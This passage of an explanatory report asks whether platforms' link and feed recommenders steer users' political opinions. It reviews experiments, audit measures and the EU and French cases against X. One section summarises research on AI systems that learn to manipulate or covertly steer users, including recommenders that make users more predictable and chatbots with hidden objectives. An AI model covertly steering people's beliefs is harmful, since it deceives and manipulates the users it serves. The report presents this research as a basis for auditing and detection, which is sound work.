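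This makes the explanation plausible, but the experiment randomized the feed rather than the follows. The algorithm changed both what people read and whom they followed, and either could have changed their opinions. The order of events is also unknown, because the researchers collected the lists of followed accounts only once, after the final survey. Some participants may have become more conservative first and then followed people they agreed with. To separate the effect of following new accounts from the effect of reading the feed, an experimenter could give everyone the algorithmic feed and randomly hide the follow button on posts by strangers.

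The people who started on each feed may also differ. Choosing the chronological feed takes some effort, and those who had chosen it were slightly older, better educated and more frequent users. Adjusting for such traits did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues could not rule out unmeasured ones, such as a desire for control. Their explanation also fits poorly with the results after seven weeks, when the figure for conservative accounts followed was 11.7% among people new to the algorithm and about 10% among people who had used it all along. If exposure kept adding conservative follows, the long-time users should have had the higher figure.

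The experiment also does not show that X intended the shift. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), attributes the shift to the feed amplifying engaging posts, which happened to be more conservative at the time.

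### How many participants are enough

The results on follows come from small groups. Gauthier and colleagues based their sample size on their budget, without a formal calculation. Only 2,387 participants shared their account names. Of these, 556 had started on the chronological feed, and 270 of them switched while 286 stayed.

A planning calculation shows how many people a repeat would need. The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect that exists. To detect a rise from p₁ to p₂ in the percentage of people who do something, the number needed in each group is

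n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. For the rise from 8.0% to 11.7% in following conservative accounts, n is about 1,000. With 270 to 286 people per group, the power would have been only about 30%.

This assumes that the percentages count people who follow at least one conservative account, as the article's text states. Another part of the article labels the measure as a share of followed accounts. The published confidence interval, 0.5 to 7.0 points, fits a share better, because a yes-or-no measure in groups this small would have an interval of about −1 to 9 points. If the measure is a share, the interval implies a standard deviation of about 20 points, so the study had about 60% power and a repeat would need around 440 people per group. With either measure, the study could easily have missed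 a real effect of this size. Small studies that do find an effect also tend to overestimate it, so a repeat should plan for a smaller one. Detecting an effect half as large requires about four times as many people.

When opinions are measured in standard deviations, an experiment needs about 15.7/d² people per group to detect an effect of size d. An effect of 0.12 requires about 1,100 people per group, and an effect of 0.03 about 17,400. If the experimenters also survey people beforehand, and answers before and after have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier answers reduces the 17,400 to about 6,300.

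Link suggestions would be harder to test than a feed, because many people ignore them. If one user in ten accepted a suggestion, and accepting it moved that user's opinion by 0.12, the average effect would be 0.012. Detecting that effect would take about 109,000 people per group if their opinions had not been surveyed beforehand.

### The null result on Facebook and Instagram

The best-known earlier experiment found no political effect. Around the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues (2023, *Science*) worked with Meta to replace the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for randomly chosen users. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

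According to Iyer's summary in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), people with the chronological feed spent less time on both platforms. On Facebook, posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of what they saw, and posts from sources on the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Polarization, knowledge of the election and political participation did not change significantly over the three months of the experiment.

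This doesn't contradict the experiment on X. Guess and colleagues only tested switching the algorithm off, which had no detectable effect on X either. If Facebook's algorithm had already influenced whom people befriended and which pages they followed, those links would have remained after the switch. But nobody tested switching the algorithm on at Facebook, so it is equally possible that it never had much political effect.

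The null result has other possible explanations. Iyer notes that three months may be too short, and that participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds, which influenced what those friends shared. Politics is also more central to X than to Facebook or Instagram. The choice of measures matters too. Party loyalty and hostility didn't change on X either, but views on policy and current events did, and these may be easier to change.

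Meta also changed the algorithm during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta introduced 63 emergency measures around the election, partly to make untrustworthy news less visible. Using separate Facebook data, they estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24%. Guess and colleagues reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures had reduced it by 24% throughout, Facebook's usual algorithm would have shown only about 22% less than the chronological feed. That is a rough upper limit on the correction, because the measures covered only part of the experiment and the two studies define untrustworthy content differently.

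Bagchi and colleagues' criticism mainly concerns misinformation, and they don't show that opinions would have moved under the usual algorithm. But they do show that random assignment can't keep a baseline recommender fixed if the platform is changing it. They also warn that a company that knows it is being studied could temporarily improve its algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's cooperation, which reduces that risk, although X could still have changed its algorithm without their knowledge.

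A companion experiment by Nyhan and colleagues tested exposure more directly. According to Iyer, the researchers cut posts from like-minded friends, groups and pages by about a third for three months and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including hostility between parties. This is fairly strong evidence that a moderate change in exposure does not always change opinions, at least in the last months of a presidential campaign.

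### Later work on X

By late 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the experiment on X or a formal reply to it. The closest thing to a check is a simulation in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), which models a switch from X's algorithmic feed to the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues had found that the algorithm increased engagement, but in the simulation the chronological feed increased it in about a third of the months. The simulation doesn't cover opinions, and it treats people as followers of an account only if they retweeted it in the previous month. Still, its results are a reason not to assume that the experiment's seven weeks in 2023 represent X in general.

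X's algorithm has changed since then as well. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes data from 715 US users in late 2024. Replies were only 6.8% of their interactions but had an outsized influence on what the algorithm showed them, so people who argued with posts they disliked saw more posts like them, especially if they were Democrats. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that X had since changed how it weighs replies. Repeating the 2023 experiment today would therefore test a different recommender, and a different result would not show that the original result was wrong.

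Other researchers have built feeds to change users' attitudes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) randomly assigned users to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, four of which were designed to reduce polarization. It reports that polarization fell without a loss of engagement. Recommending links, rather than ranking posts, with the same aim would be targeted steering.

### Offering people news outlets to follow

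An experiment on Facebook came closer to link recommendation. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) recruited American users through advertisements in early 2018 and randomly divided them into three groups. Levy invited one group to follow as many as four liberal news outlets, such as MSNBC, and another to follow as many as four conservative ones, such as Fox News. The third group received no offer. Participants accepted by clicking Facebook's ordinary "Like Page" button and were not paid to do so. About half of those with an offer followed at least one outlet. Facebook's algorithm then determined which of the outlets' posts they saw.

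Of the 37,494 people who completed the first survey, 17,635 answered another about two months later. A smaller group installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds and the news sites they visited. The offers changed what people read. In the first two weeks, the news sites visited by the two groups given offers differed in slant by 14% of the usual difference between liberals and conservatives.

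Their opinions on political issues and politicians did not measurably change, and Levy's estimates were precise enough to rule out a large effect. But people offered outlets from the other side ended up slightly less hostile to the opposing party, by 0.03 standard deviations, than people offered outlets from their own. About half accepted the offer, so the effect on those who did was about twice as large, 0.06. The gap between their warmth toward the two parties shrank by about one degree on a 100-degree scale.

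On X, users' views on the issues changed but their feelings about the parties did not, while Levy found the reverse. The results may differ because of the platforms, the years or the accounts involved, since established news outlets are quite different from political activists. A test for steering should therefore measure both issue views and feelings about the parties.

Researchers also disagree about how people react to opposing political views. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) cites an experiment by Bail and colleagues (2018), in which seeing opposing views selected by a bot for a month made Republicans substantially more conservative and had no significant effect on Democrats. Other experiments have found little such backlash. In the 2022 audit of Twitter, accounts that started with a Republican and followed the platform's suggestions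 ended up with more mixed networks than accounts that copied retweets. Levy's result suggests that a more mixed network might make a real user less hostile to Democrats, whereas Bail's suggests that it might make a Republican more conservative.

Levy also found that Facebook showed people fewer posts from outlets on the other side, even after they had followed those outlets, so the feed weakened links that users had accepted. People don't always accept offers as readily as Levy's participants did. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) reports a field experiment with followers of misinformation in which nudges did not change whom they followed.

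Levy chose the outlets, so the experiment shows what a one-time offer of news outlets can do, and not what Facebook's own recommender did.

### LinkedIn's experiments with "People You May Know"

In experiments in 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn randomly assigned more than 20 million members to different versions of its link recommender, "People You May Know". Some versions led members to form more weak ties, which are links to people with whom they share few contacts, and others led to fewer. Members formed about two billion new connections during the experiments and started 600,000 new jobs. LinkedIn was studying whether weak ties help people find work, and it did not measure opinions.

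The analysis uses the randomly assigned version as an instrumental variable, because ambitious people may both make more contacts and change jobs more often, which would make a direct comparison of members with many and few weak ties misleading. It estimates how many extra weak ties each version caused, then relates only those extra ties to job changes. For example, if one version gives members 0.2 more weak ties on average and leads to 0.0002 more job changes per member, the effect of one weak tie is 0.0002/0.2, or 0.001 job changes.

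New links affected job changes. Links to people with a moderate number of shared contacts helped more than links to very close or very distant contacts.

The same method could measure steering if survey answers replaced the job data. It would require that the recommender affected opinions only through the links it created. If one version also made people spend longer on the site and see more political advertisements, the estimated effect of the links would wrongly include the effect of the advertisements.

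Most versions in the 2019 experiment had around 900,000 members. If all of them answered a survey, the smallest average difference in opinion LinkedIn could detect between two versions would be about 0.004 standard deviations. If 1% answered, it would be about 0.04. A platform's advantage over outside researchers is therefore much larger in measuring links than in measuring opinions.

### A voting game

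In laboratory experiments, researchers can place people in a network themselves, so they know exactly who sees whom. For *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (2019), Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues recruited 2,520 people online to play a voting game. Each game had 24 places, divided equally between a yellow and a purple party. For four minutes, players could change how they intended to vote while watching a poll of other players' intentions. Each player's position in the network determined whose intentions the poll included.

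A party won if it got more than 60% of the final vote, or at least 15 of 24 votes. Players earned $2 if their own party won, 50 cents if the other party won and nothing if neither did, so they had a reason to vote for the other party if their own seemed to be losing.

In electoral gerrymandering, a party draws districts so that its opponents waste votes. Stewart and colleagues showed that a network can cause a party to waste influence in the same way. Suppose the yellow and purple parties have 12 players each. Every player sees a poll of six others and appears in six others' polls, so all have equal reach. The yellow players then appear in polls 72 times in total. If 18 players each see four yellow and two purple players, their polls use up all 72 yellow appearances, and the other six players see only purple. Eighteen of the 24 polls now show a yellow majority, although the parties are the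 same size. The purple party has wasted half its influence on six of its own members, who already supported it.

To measure this, let Δ be the proportion of people in a player's poll who belong to that player's party. The player's influence assortment is

a = Δ if Δ is at least 1/2, and a = −(1 − Δ) otherwise

Assortment is positive for players who mostly see their own side and negative for those who mostly see the other. An evenly split poll counts as zero in the experiment, although the published formula gives 0.5. The influence gap is one party's average assortment minus the other's.

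In the example, each of the 12 yellow players sees four of their own party out of six, so yellow's average is 0.67. Six purple players each see two of their own out of six (−0.67) and the other six see only their own (1), so purple's average is 0.17. The influence gap is 0.5 in yellow's favour, the same as in the experiment's main test.

| Network | Favoured party's average vote | Games with a winner |
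|---|---|---|
| Balanced polls | no favoured party | 55% |
| Influence gap of 0.5 | 57% | 45% |
| Both parties mostly see their own side | no favoured party | 15% |

With a gap of 0.5, the favoured party averaged 57% of the vote (confidence interval 53% to 60%) and won significantly more often than its opponent. In some games its share reached 67%. Six automated players that never changed their vote, placed where they helped one party most, raised that party's average to 53%. When both parties mostly saw their own side, neither gained votes, but games usually ended in deadlock.

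This is good evidence that the choice of who sees whom can change a group's decision. But the players may not have changed their minds. They belonged to arbitrary colour groups and switched votes to avoid earning nothing. Real voters don't receive money for joining the winning side, so a similar gap could have a much smaller effect on a real election.

### Could the influence gap serve as a warning?

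The influence gap is a practical measure of possible steering because it requires only party labels and a record of who sees whom. An outsider could calculate it from public follow records, such as Bluesky's, without a survey or access to the platform's candidate lists. In Stewart and colleagues' simulations of larger networks, the gap accounted for at least 40% of the differences in vote share between networks.

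It also works reasonably well in the ring of six from the DeGroot model, where users 1 and 4 hold opinion 1 and the others hold 0. Treating the two opinions as parties, the gap for opinion 1 starts at −1. Linking users 1 and 4 raises it to −0.67, and linking users 2 and 5 lowers it to −1.33. For all nine possible new friendships, the gap moves in the same direction as the consensus value. The sizes don't match, though, since those two links change the gap equally but the first raises the consensus value by 0.095 and the second lowers it by only 0.048. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the average opinion would not move, so a warning based on the gap would be false.

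The measure also jumps at the halfway point. If a user follows 100 partisan accounts and the number from the user's own party falls from 51 to 49, assortment drops from 0.51 to −0.51. A fall from 99 to 51 lowers it by less than half as much. A few wrong party labels could therefore change the result considerably if many users follow similar numbers of accounts from each party. An auditor could recalculate the gap with slightly altered labels to check how stable it is.

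The gap counts every user within a party equally, so it would barely change if a handful of links were shown to very influential people, even though those links are the most effective ones in the DeGroot model. It also ignores changes of opinion within a party. And it can be zero when both parties are isolated, as in the games that ended in deadlock, so an auditor should report the average assortment alongside it.

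A gap is weak evidence of what caused it. Stewart and colleagues found gaps favouring Republicans among political blogs in 2004 and in Twitter mentions in 2010, and one favouring Democrats in a network of news sources in 2016. They also found gaps between governing and other parties in the bill co-sponsorship networks of six of eight European legislative chambers. No link recommender created those legislative networks, and such gaps can form without anyone planning them.

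The gap is therefore more useful for comparing networks than as a fixed threshold for concern. An auditor could calculate how much a month of recommended follows changed the gap, and compare that with the change from the same number of follows chosen by a baseline recommender. A persistent difference in one party's favour would justify closer investigation, including a survey of opinions.

### The experiment nobody has published

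None of these experiments tested every step from a platform's suggestion to a shift in the distribution of users' opinions. The table shows which steps each one tested.

| Experiment | What was random | Suggestion to link | Link to exposure | Exposure to opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | Feed on X | Only through posts in the feed | Suggestive evidence | Yes, views on issues moved |
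| Guess and colleagues | Feed on Facebook and Instagram | No | No | Yes, no effect found |
| Levy | Offers of news outlets | Yes, but chosen by the researcher | Yes | Yes, feelings moved but opinions did not |
| LinkedIn | Friend suggestions | Yes | No | No, measured jobs |
| Stewart and colleagues | Place in a small network | No | Set by the experimenter | Votes in a game |

Only the voting game measured the outcome for whole groups. The other experiments compared individuals, which can misestimate steering because users influence one another. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomized experiments on social media can miss feedback and effects that appear only in the system as a whole.

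Suppose a recommender directly moves each user's opinion by 0.10, and everyone also moves by half the average direct shift among their contacts. If half of each user's contacts have the recommender, everyone's opinion moves by another 0.025. Users with the recommender therefore move by 0.125 and those without it by 0.025, so the experiment measures a difference of 0.10. If the platform gave the recommender to everyone, opinions would move by 0.15. The experiment could underestimate the effect even more in a connected DeGroot network, because both groups would eventually reach the same consensus value and the measured difference would be zero, however far the recommender had moved them all.

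A better experiment would assign whole communities, such as cities or universities with few links between them, to different link recommenders. The platform would survey the same people before and after, and record which suggestions they saw and accepted. This takes many more participants, because people in one community tend to change their opinions together. With 1,000 participants per community and a correlation of just 0.01 between their changes, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11 (the design effect). Detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations would then take about 69,000 people per recommender, in 69 communities, instead of 6,300.

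## Evidence of purpose from objectives, code and investigations

Experiments can show that link recommendations changed users' opinions, but evidence of whether the platform intended this has to come from the recommender's training objective, its code, and internal records that regulators and courts can demand.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It mainly concerns systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it, so it needs a definition of intent that applies to software.

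A system has an incentive to change its users if doing so would increase its reward in training. Carroll and colleagues look for such incentives using causal influence diagrams, which trace how a system's decisions affect its reward. If a path from the decisions to the reward runs through users' opinions, the system has an incentive to change those opinions.

A link recommender rewarded only when users accept a suggestion on the spot has no incentive from that reward to change their opinions. Opinions may affect whether users accept, but the suggestion has no time to change those opinions before the reward arrives. If the reward also depends on how much the user later likes and shares the new contact's posts, the recommender has an incentive to change opinions in whichever direction produces more likes. The suggestion leads to a follow, the follow changes what the user reads, and reading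 changes the user's opinions, which affect what the user likes. Carroll and colleagues add that the incentive depends on how much influence the system has over people and how far ahead it optimizes.

A system may never act on its incentives, perhaps because it has too little data to discover them, so Carroll and colleagues treat intent separately. They say a system intends an effect if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Under one definition they discuss, an action is intended if the system had alternatives and expected none of them to serve its objective better. To check this, an auditor would need the system's objective and its model of the world, but many systems have no explicit world model.

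They also describe a more practical approach, which is to change how a system's actions affect the world and see whether its behaviour adapts. An auditor could train one copy of a link recommender on simulated users who are influenced by their contacts, and another on users who never change their minds. If both copies suggest linking users 1 and 4, who hold the minority opinion in the ring of six, the effect on opinion is not the reason for the suggestion. If only the first copy suggests it, the effect on opinion probably is the reason. This is close to a direct test for targeted steering. The auditor has to retrain the recommender, because a finished model would keep making the suggestions it had already learned.

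Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Most users know that "People You May Know" is a list of suggestions, but few know why a particular name is on it. Surveys measure covertness unreliably, because people may misunderstand the system, and asking whether it influences them may prompt them to say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies the same concepts to European law, considers covertness a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. Covertness is weak evidence that a link recommender is meant to steer opinions, since ordinary recommenders are opaque too.

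Judging whether steering is harmful takes a value judgement as well as a baseline. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition under which an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. By that standard, targeted steering that made partisans less hostile to each other might be harmless. They suggest asking users what influence they want, and whether they approve of a change afterwards. The answers could help separate welcome from unwelcome steering, but they would not show whether a platform had steered anyone on purpose.

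### How a recommender can learn to change its users

A recommender can come to favour suggestions that change its users even if nobody designed it to. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave an early account of how this happens in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data that the system itself causes. A recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve by learning more about its users or by making them more predictable. Designers usually want only the first. Whether the recommender acts on the incentive to make users more predictable can depend on the training method.

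Krueger and colleagues built a simple "unit test" for whether a system reduces its prediction error by changing what it has to predict. At each step, the system predicts two numbers. The first is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the best prediction for it is 0.5. But a prediction above 0.5 makes the second number less variable at the next step, and so easier to predict. A system fails the test to the extent that its first prediction exceeds 0.5. For example, predicting 0.6 raises the average squared error on the first number from 0.25 to 0.26. If this lowers the error on the second number at the next step by 0.05, the system's total error falls by 0.04.

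Ordinary supervised learning minimizes the error at each step separately, so it does not favor accepting the extra 0.01. Population-based training can favor it, because it runs many copies of a system side by side and periodically replaces the worst performers with modified versions of the best. Copies that make their own later tasks easier perform better over time and are kept, without any of them having to plan ahead.

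In simulations of content recommendation, recommenders trained this way made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. They also changed users more than other recommenders that performed equally well. These simulations show how such an incentive can take effect, but not that any social network has acted on one.

A similar process could occur when a company compares versions of a friend recommender. Suppose users accept 10% of version A's suggestions every month. Version B mostly suggests people from a user's close-knit group. Users accept 9.5% of its suggestions in the first month, then 11% and 12% as their circles narrow and their choices become easier to predict. The company would keep A if it looked only at the first month, but it would keep B if it compared three-month averages, because B's average is 10.8%. After several years of such choices, the company could have a recommender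 that separates groups with different opinions, even if no engineer had considered opinions. Carroll and colleagues likewise warn that routine retraining and tuning can push a system towards long-term manipulation.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by regularly moving systems between environments, so that if one system made its users more predictable, another would benefit. This worked in the unit tests but not well in the content simulations.

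A recommender may systematically favor links that change users' opinions even if nobody at the company decided that it should. In that case, searching the code for political terms would find nothing. Records of past tests would be more useful, because they would show which measures the company compared, over what period, and which versions it rejected.

### Predicting a shift before launch

Before deploying a new recommender, a platform could also estimate how it would change users' preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to do this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Their method uses past records to learn how users' preferences respond to recommendations, then predicts the shift that the new recommender would cause. It compares this prediction with "safe shifts", which are changes the designers consider acceptable, such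 as those that would occur under random recommendations. Designers can then train the recommender with a penalty for departing from these safe shifts.

In simulations, penalized recommenders stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts than unpenalized ones. The estimated scores also ranked the recommenders in the same order as scores calculated from the simulated users' true preferences.

Applied to link recommendations, the method might predict that average support for a proposal will rise from 0.50 to 0.52 with random suggestions and to 0.58 with a new recommender. The new recommender would be responsible for the difference of 0.06. If the company saw this prediction and launched the recommender anyway, it could not call the effect unforeseen, though it might have wanted only to increase engagement. Targeted steering would become a more likely explanation if the company had also rejected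 a version that was just as engaging but without this effect.

The method has to infer preferences from behaviour because they can't be observed directly. For links, it would also have to predict how one user's new contacts affect other users. Choosing the safe baseline is also a political decision. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that without the recommender, people might have moved left, moved right or become more polarized, and that it isn't obvious which of those changes should count as safe.

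More recent research has studied covert influence on real people, though with chatbots rather than link recommenders. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. It measures changes in people's beliefs to test whether an interface that exposes manipulation can protect them. It cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions without being told which tactics to use.

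The researchers in that experiment chose the hidden objectives, so they knew the purpose for certain. Researchers could test audits of link recommenders the same way, by building several recommenders, giving some a secret political objective, and seeing whether auditors could tell which ones.

### What published code can show

Published code can reveal an explicit rule, such as an instruction to promote a particular politician. It reveals much less about a recommender that has learned its preferences from data. X's feed code, for example, multiplies the predicted probability of each action, such as a like or a reply, by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a link recommender scored accounts in the same way:

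| Suggested account | Chance of a follow | Chance of later engagement | Score if both weigh 1 | Score if engagement weighs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

The order of accounts depends on the formula, its weights and the probabilities from a trained model. If that model had learned to overestimate the probabilities for one party's accounts, the published code would look the same.

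Twitter (now X) published much of its recommendation code in March 2023, but not the trained models or some key parameters. Carroll, Chan and colleagues considered the models' learned weights the most important missing component for auditing manipulation. The release is still relevant to link recommendations because X's overview of the code lists the service that recommends accounts to follow.

The 2023 code also measured how often the platform served posts from specific groups of users, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. Twitter soon removed that part. Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, says earlier versions of the code revealed preferences for Elon Musk's posts and measurements that favoured Republicans over Democrats. But Twitter described the deleted code as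 "stats collection", and counting a group's posts doesn't promote them, since a company might count them either to prevent bias or to create it.

To find out which, an investigator would need to know how the company used the counts. Suppose it made ten launch decisions, each between two versions with equal engagement, and chose the version that helped the same party every time. If politics played no part and each version was equally likely to be chosen, the probability of all ten choices favouring that party would be 1 in 1,024. The versions might have differed in some other way, such as cost, so the investigator would also want the written reasons for each decision.

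X published new feed code on January 20, 2026. Musk had promised to release all the code that recommends posts and advertisements, and to repeat this every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The new system relies on a model based on Grok, the AI from Musk's company xAI, and X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature. Wiedemann argues that this makes the code less transparent than before because any bias is now in the trained model, which is a sound reason to examine the model. Wiedemann also says the model favours right-wing content because anger attracts engagement, but nobody can confirm this from the published code without the model.

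A May 15 update to the public code for X's "For You" feed added a small trained model and a source of "who to follow" suggestions. In *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, the developer Aras found that these suggestions come from a separate source and that the feed software inserts them among the posts. The code therefore shows where suggested accounts appear, but not why X chose them. Part of the code doesn't compile because 16 files refer to a module that X left out.

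In July, Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase after a security review. He also said outside reviewers could check whether the running system matched the published code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, noted that earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

A larger release followed in August, 10 to 15 times the size of the previous one, according to Global Dating Insights' *X Opens More of Its Ranking Algorithm Code to The Public*. It included the scoring formula's weights for different signals and a tool to show whether X had intervened in the ranking of an account or post. An anonymous guide, *What's missing*, lists the weights inside the live trained model and the store of who follows whom among the omissions. Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, describes the release as the code for the "For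 You" timeline. The release therefore doesn't appear to reveal how X chooses which accounts to suggest.

| Release | Follow suggestions | Important omissions |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Includes the recommendation service | Trained models, some key parameters |
| January 2026 | Feed code only | Trained model, scoring weights |
| May 2026 | Shows where they enter the feed | Live model, shared module |
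| August 2026 | No sign of how X chooses them | Live model, store of follows |

The outside check that Musk promised could be more useful than additional code. Reviewers could run a sample of past requests through the published code with the live model and compare the results with what users saw. They would also need the settings of any experiments running at the time, or they might mistake an ordinary test for a discrepancy. A match would show what the system did, but reviewers would still need the company's records to learn why it trained the system that way.

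### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders some access to such records. Article 27 requires online platforms, except small ones, to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, and to explain which criteria matter most and why.

X's public description of its account recommendations lists 30 signals, including a user's location, phone contacts, likes and follows. For each signal, X states whether it helps to find, filter or rank accounts, but not how much weight it has. A reader therefore can't tell from the list whether likes matter more than location, or whether a combination of signals acts as a proxy for political views.

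Stricter rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) summarizes Articles 34 and 35, which require these platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including negative effects on elections and public debate. Platforms must consider how their recommender systems contribute to these risks. They must also pay for an independent audit every year and offer a version of each recommender that is not based on profiling. Under Article 40, regulators can demand data and explanations of how a recommender works and how the company tested it. Approved researchers can also request data to study systemic risks.

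Article 40 could be particularly useful for detecting steering, because researchers could use it to request the candidate lists and acceptance predictions needed to test suggested links. Platforms can ask regulators to change a request on grounds such as security or trade secrets, so researchers may not get every record they want even if their project is approved.

The risk assessments are less dependable because platforms write their own. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, even though X had built the chatbot into its service. A platform could similarly say little about its link recommender. The annual audit is meant to catch such gaps, but an auditor who only checks whether the company followed its own procedure may not test the recommender's effects.

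The law also doesn't require proof of purpose. A platform can break it simply by failing to assess the risk that its recommender will distort an election, so a finding against a platform under these articles would not establish targeted steering.

### The EU and French proceedings against X

The European Commission opened proceedings against X on December 18, 2023, partly over the risks of its recommender systems. It has since fined X €120 million, but not over its recommender. That decision, on December 5, 2025, concerned deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data, according to IT-Online. The finding on data access is still relevant because outsiders can't test a recommender without data.

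On January 26, 2026, the Commission widened its investigation of the recommender, as announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced all systemic risks from its recommender systems. These include the effects of switching to a Grok-based system, according to a statement quoted in CGTN's *EU investigates Grok and X's recommender systems* (2026). The Commission opened a separate investigation into Grok itself on the same day.

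In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to comply with EU rules, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The plan presumably addresses the violations found in the December decision. By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have announced any finding on X's recommender.

The Commission has gone further with TikTok. In November 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's recommender breaks the law by drawing users into harmful "rabbit holes" (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). TikTok can still contest the finding, which concerns the effects of the feed's design rather than an attempt to change opinions.

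The French criminal case began in early 2025 after complaints from members of parliament and includes an allegation of algorithmic bias, according to Morales's *Justicia francesa cita a declarar a Musk y allana sede de X* (2026). Police searched X's Paris office on February 3, 2026. By then the alleged offences included boosting engagement with far-right content and allowing Grok to create sexualized images of women and children, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026).

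Musk did not appear for questioning on April 20. On May 7, the prosecutor's office announced that investigating judges would take over the case, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The office asked the judges to place Musk, former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. In France, this step means judges see serious or consistent evidence of involvement in an offence, but it is not a finding of guilt. Deputy prosecutor Johanna Brousse still calls for Musk to be placed under formal investigation in a book due out in September, Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026) reports.

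X denies the allegations. In a July 2025 statement, it called the French investigation politically motivated and said it had refused to give the authorities access to its recommendation algorithm and data on users' posts. The refusal leaves outsiders unable to check the denial, but it is not evidence of guilt, since a company may have commercial and privacy reasons to protect them.

None of the reported allegations is specifically about follow suggestions. The French case is still more likely than the EU case to produce evidence of purpose, because criminal offences usually require intent and investigators can seize internal messages. The EU case could succeed without that evidence.

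### Did Meta make users follow Donald Trump?

After Donald Trump's inauguration on January 20, 2025, some users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads found that their accounts were following Trump and Vice President JD Vance. They accused Meta, which owns the platforms, of adding the follows without their consent. If true, this would have been more direct than a recommendation, because users would have had no chance to decline.

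Meta said official accounts had changed hands. When a new president takes office, the White House account and its followers pass to the new administration, while the old posts move to an archive. Anyone who had followed the official account under Joe Biden therefore followed it under Trump. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company had used the same procedure at the previous change of president. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy director whose team had set up the procedure for the 2017 handover, confirmed this. In the PolitiFact fact-check *No, Meta isn't forcing users to follow Trump*, Swann (2025) rated the accusation false.

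The follower counts support Meta's explanation. On January 22, Biden's archived Facebook account and the presidential account that Trump had taken over each had 11 million followers. If Meta had made Facebook users in general follow Trump's account, it would have had far more. But the two counts could differ by almost a million and still both round to 11 million, and some people were choosing to follow or unfollow the account, so the counts can't rule out a smaller number of forced follows.

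KSL's *US Meta users report automatic refollows of president, VP accounts*, a Reuters story, quotes people who had unfollowed the accounts and then found they were following them again, which the transfer doesn't explain. Some said this had happened more than once, or after they had blocked the accounts. Stone said follow and unfollow requests might take some time to go through during the handover. A delayed request could make an unfollowed account reappear, so this explanation is plausible, but Stone gave no data to support it.

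The procedure also gives little reason to suspect a political aim. It passed Barack Obama's official followers to Trump in 2017 and Trump's to Biden in 2021, so it helps whoever has just won. But it did change what people saw. If someone follows 100 accounts and one switches from opinion 0 to opinion 1, the average opinion among those accounts rises by 0.01, even though the person hasn't followed anyone new. An audit that counted only new links would miss this change.

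Meta's logs could settle the matter if they recorded when each follow and unfollow happened and whether a person or Meta's software started it. They would also need to identify each account by a permanent number, because the username now belongs to a different administration.

| Explanation | What the logs should show |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transfer | The user followed the official account before January 20 and had not asked to unfollow it |
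| Delayed unfollowing | The user's request arrived, but the software completed it hours or days later |
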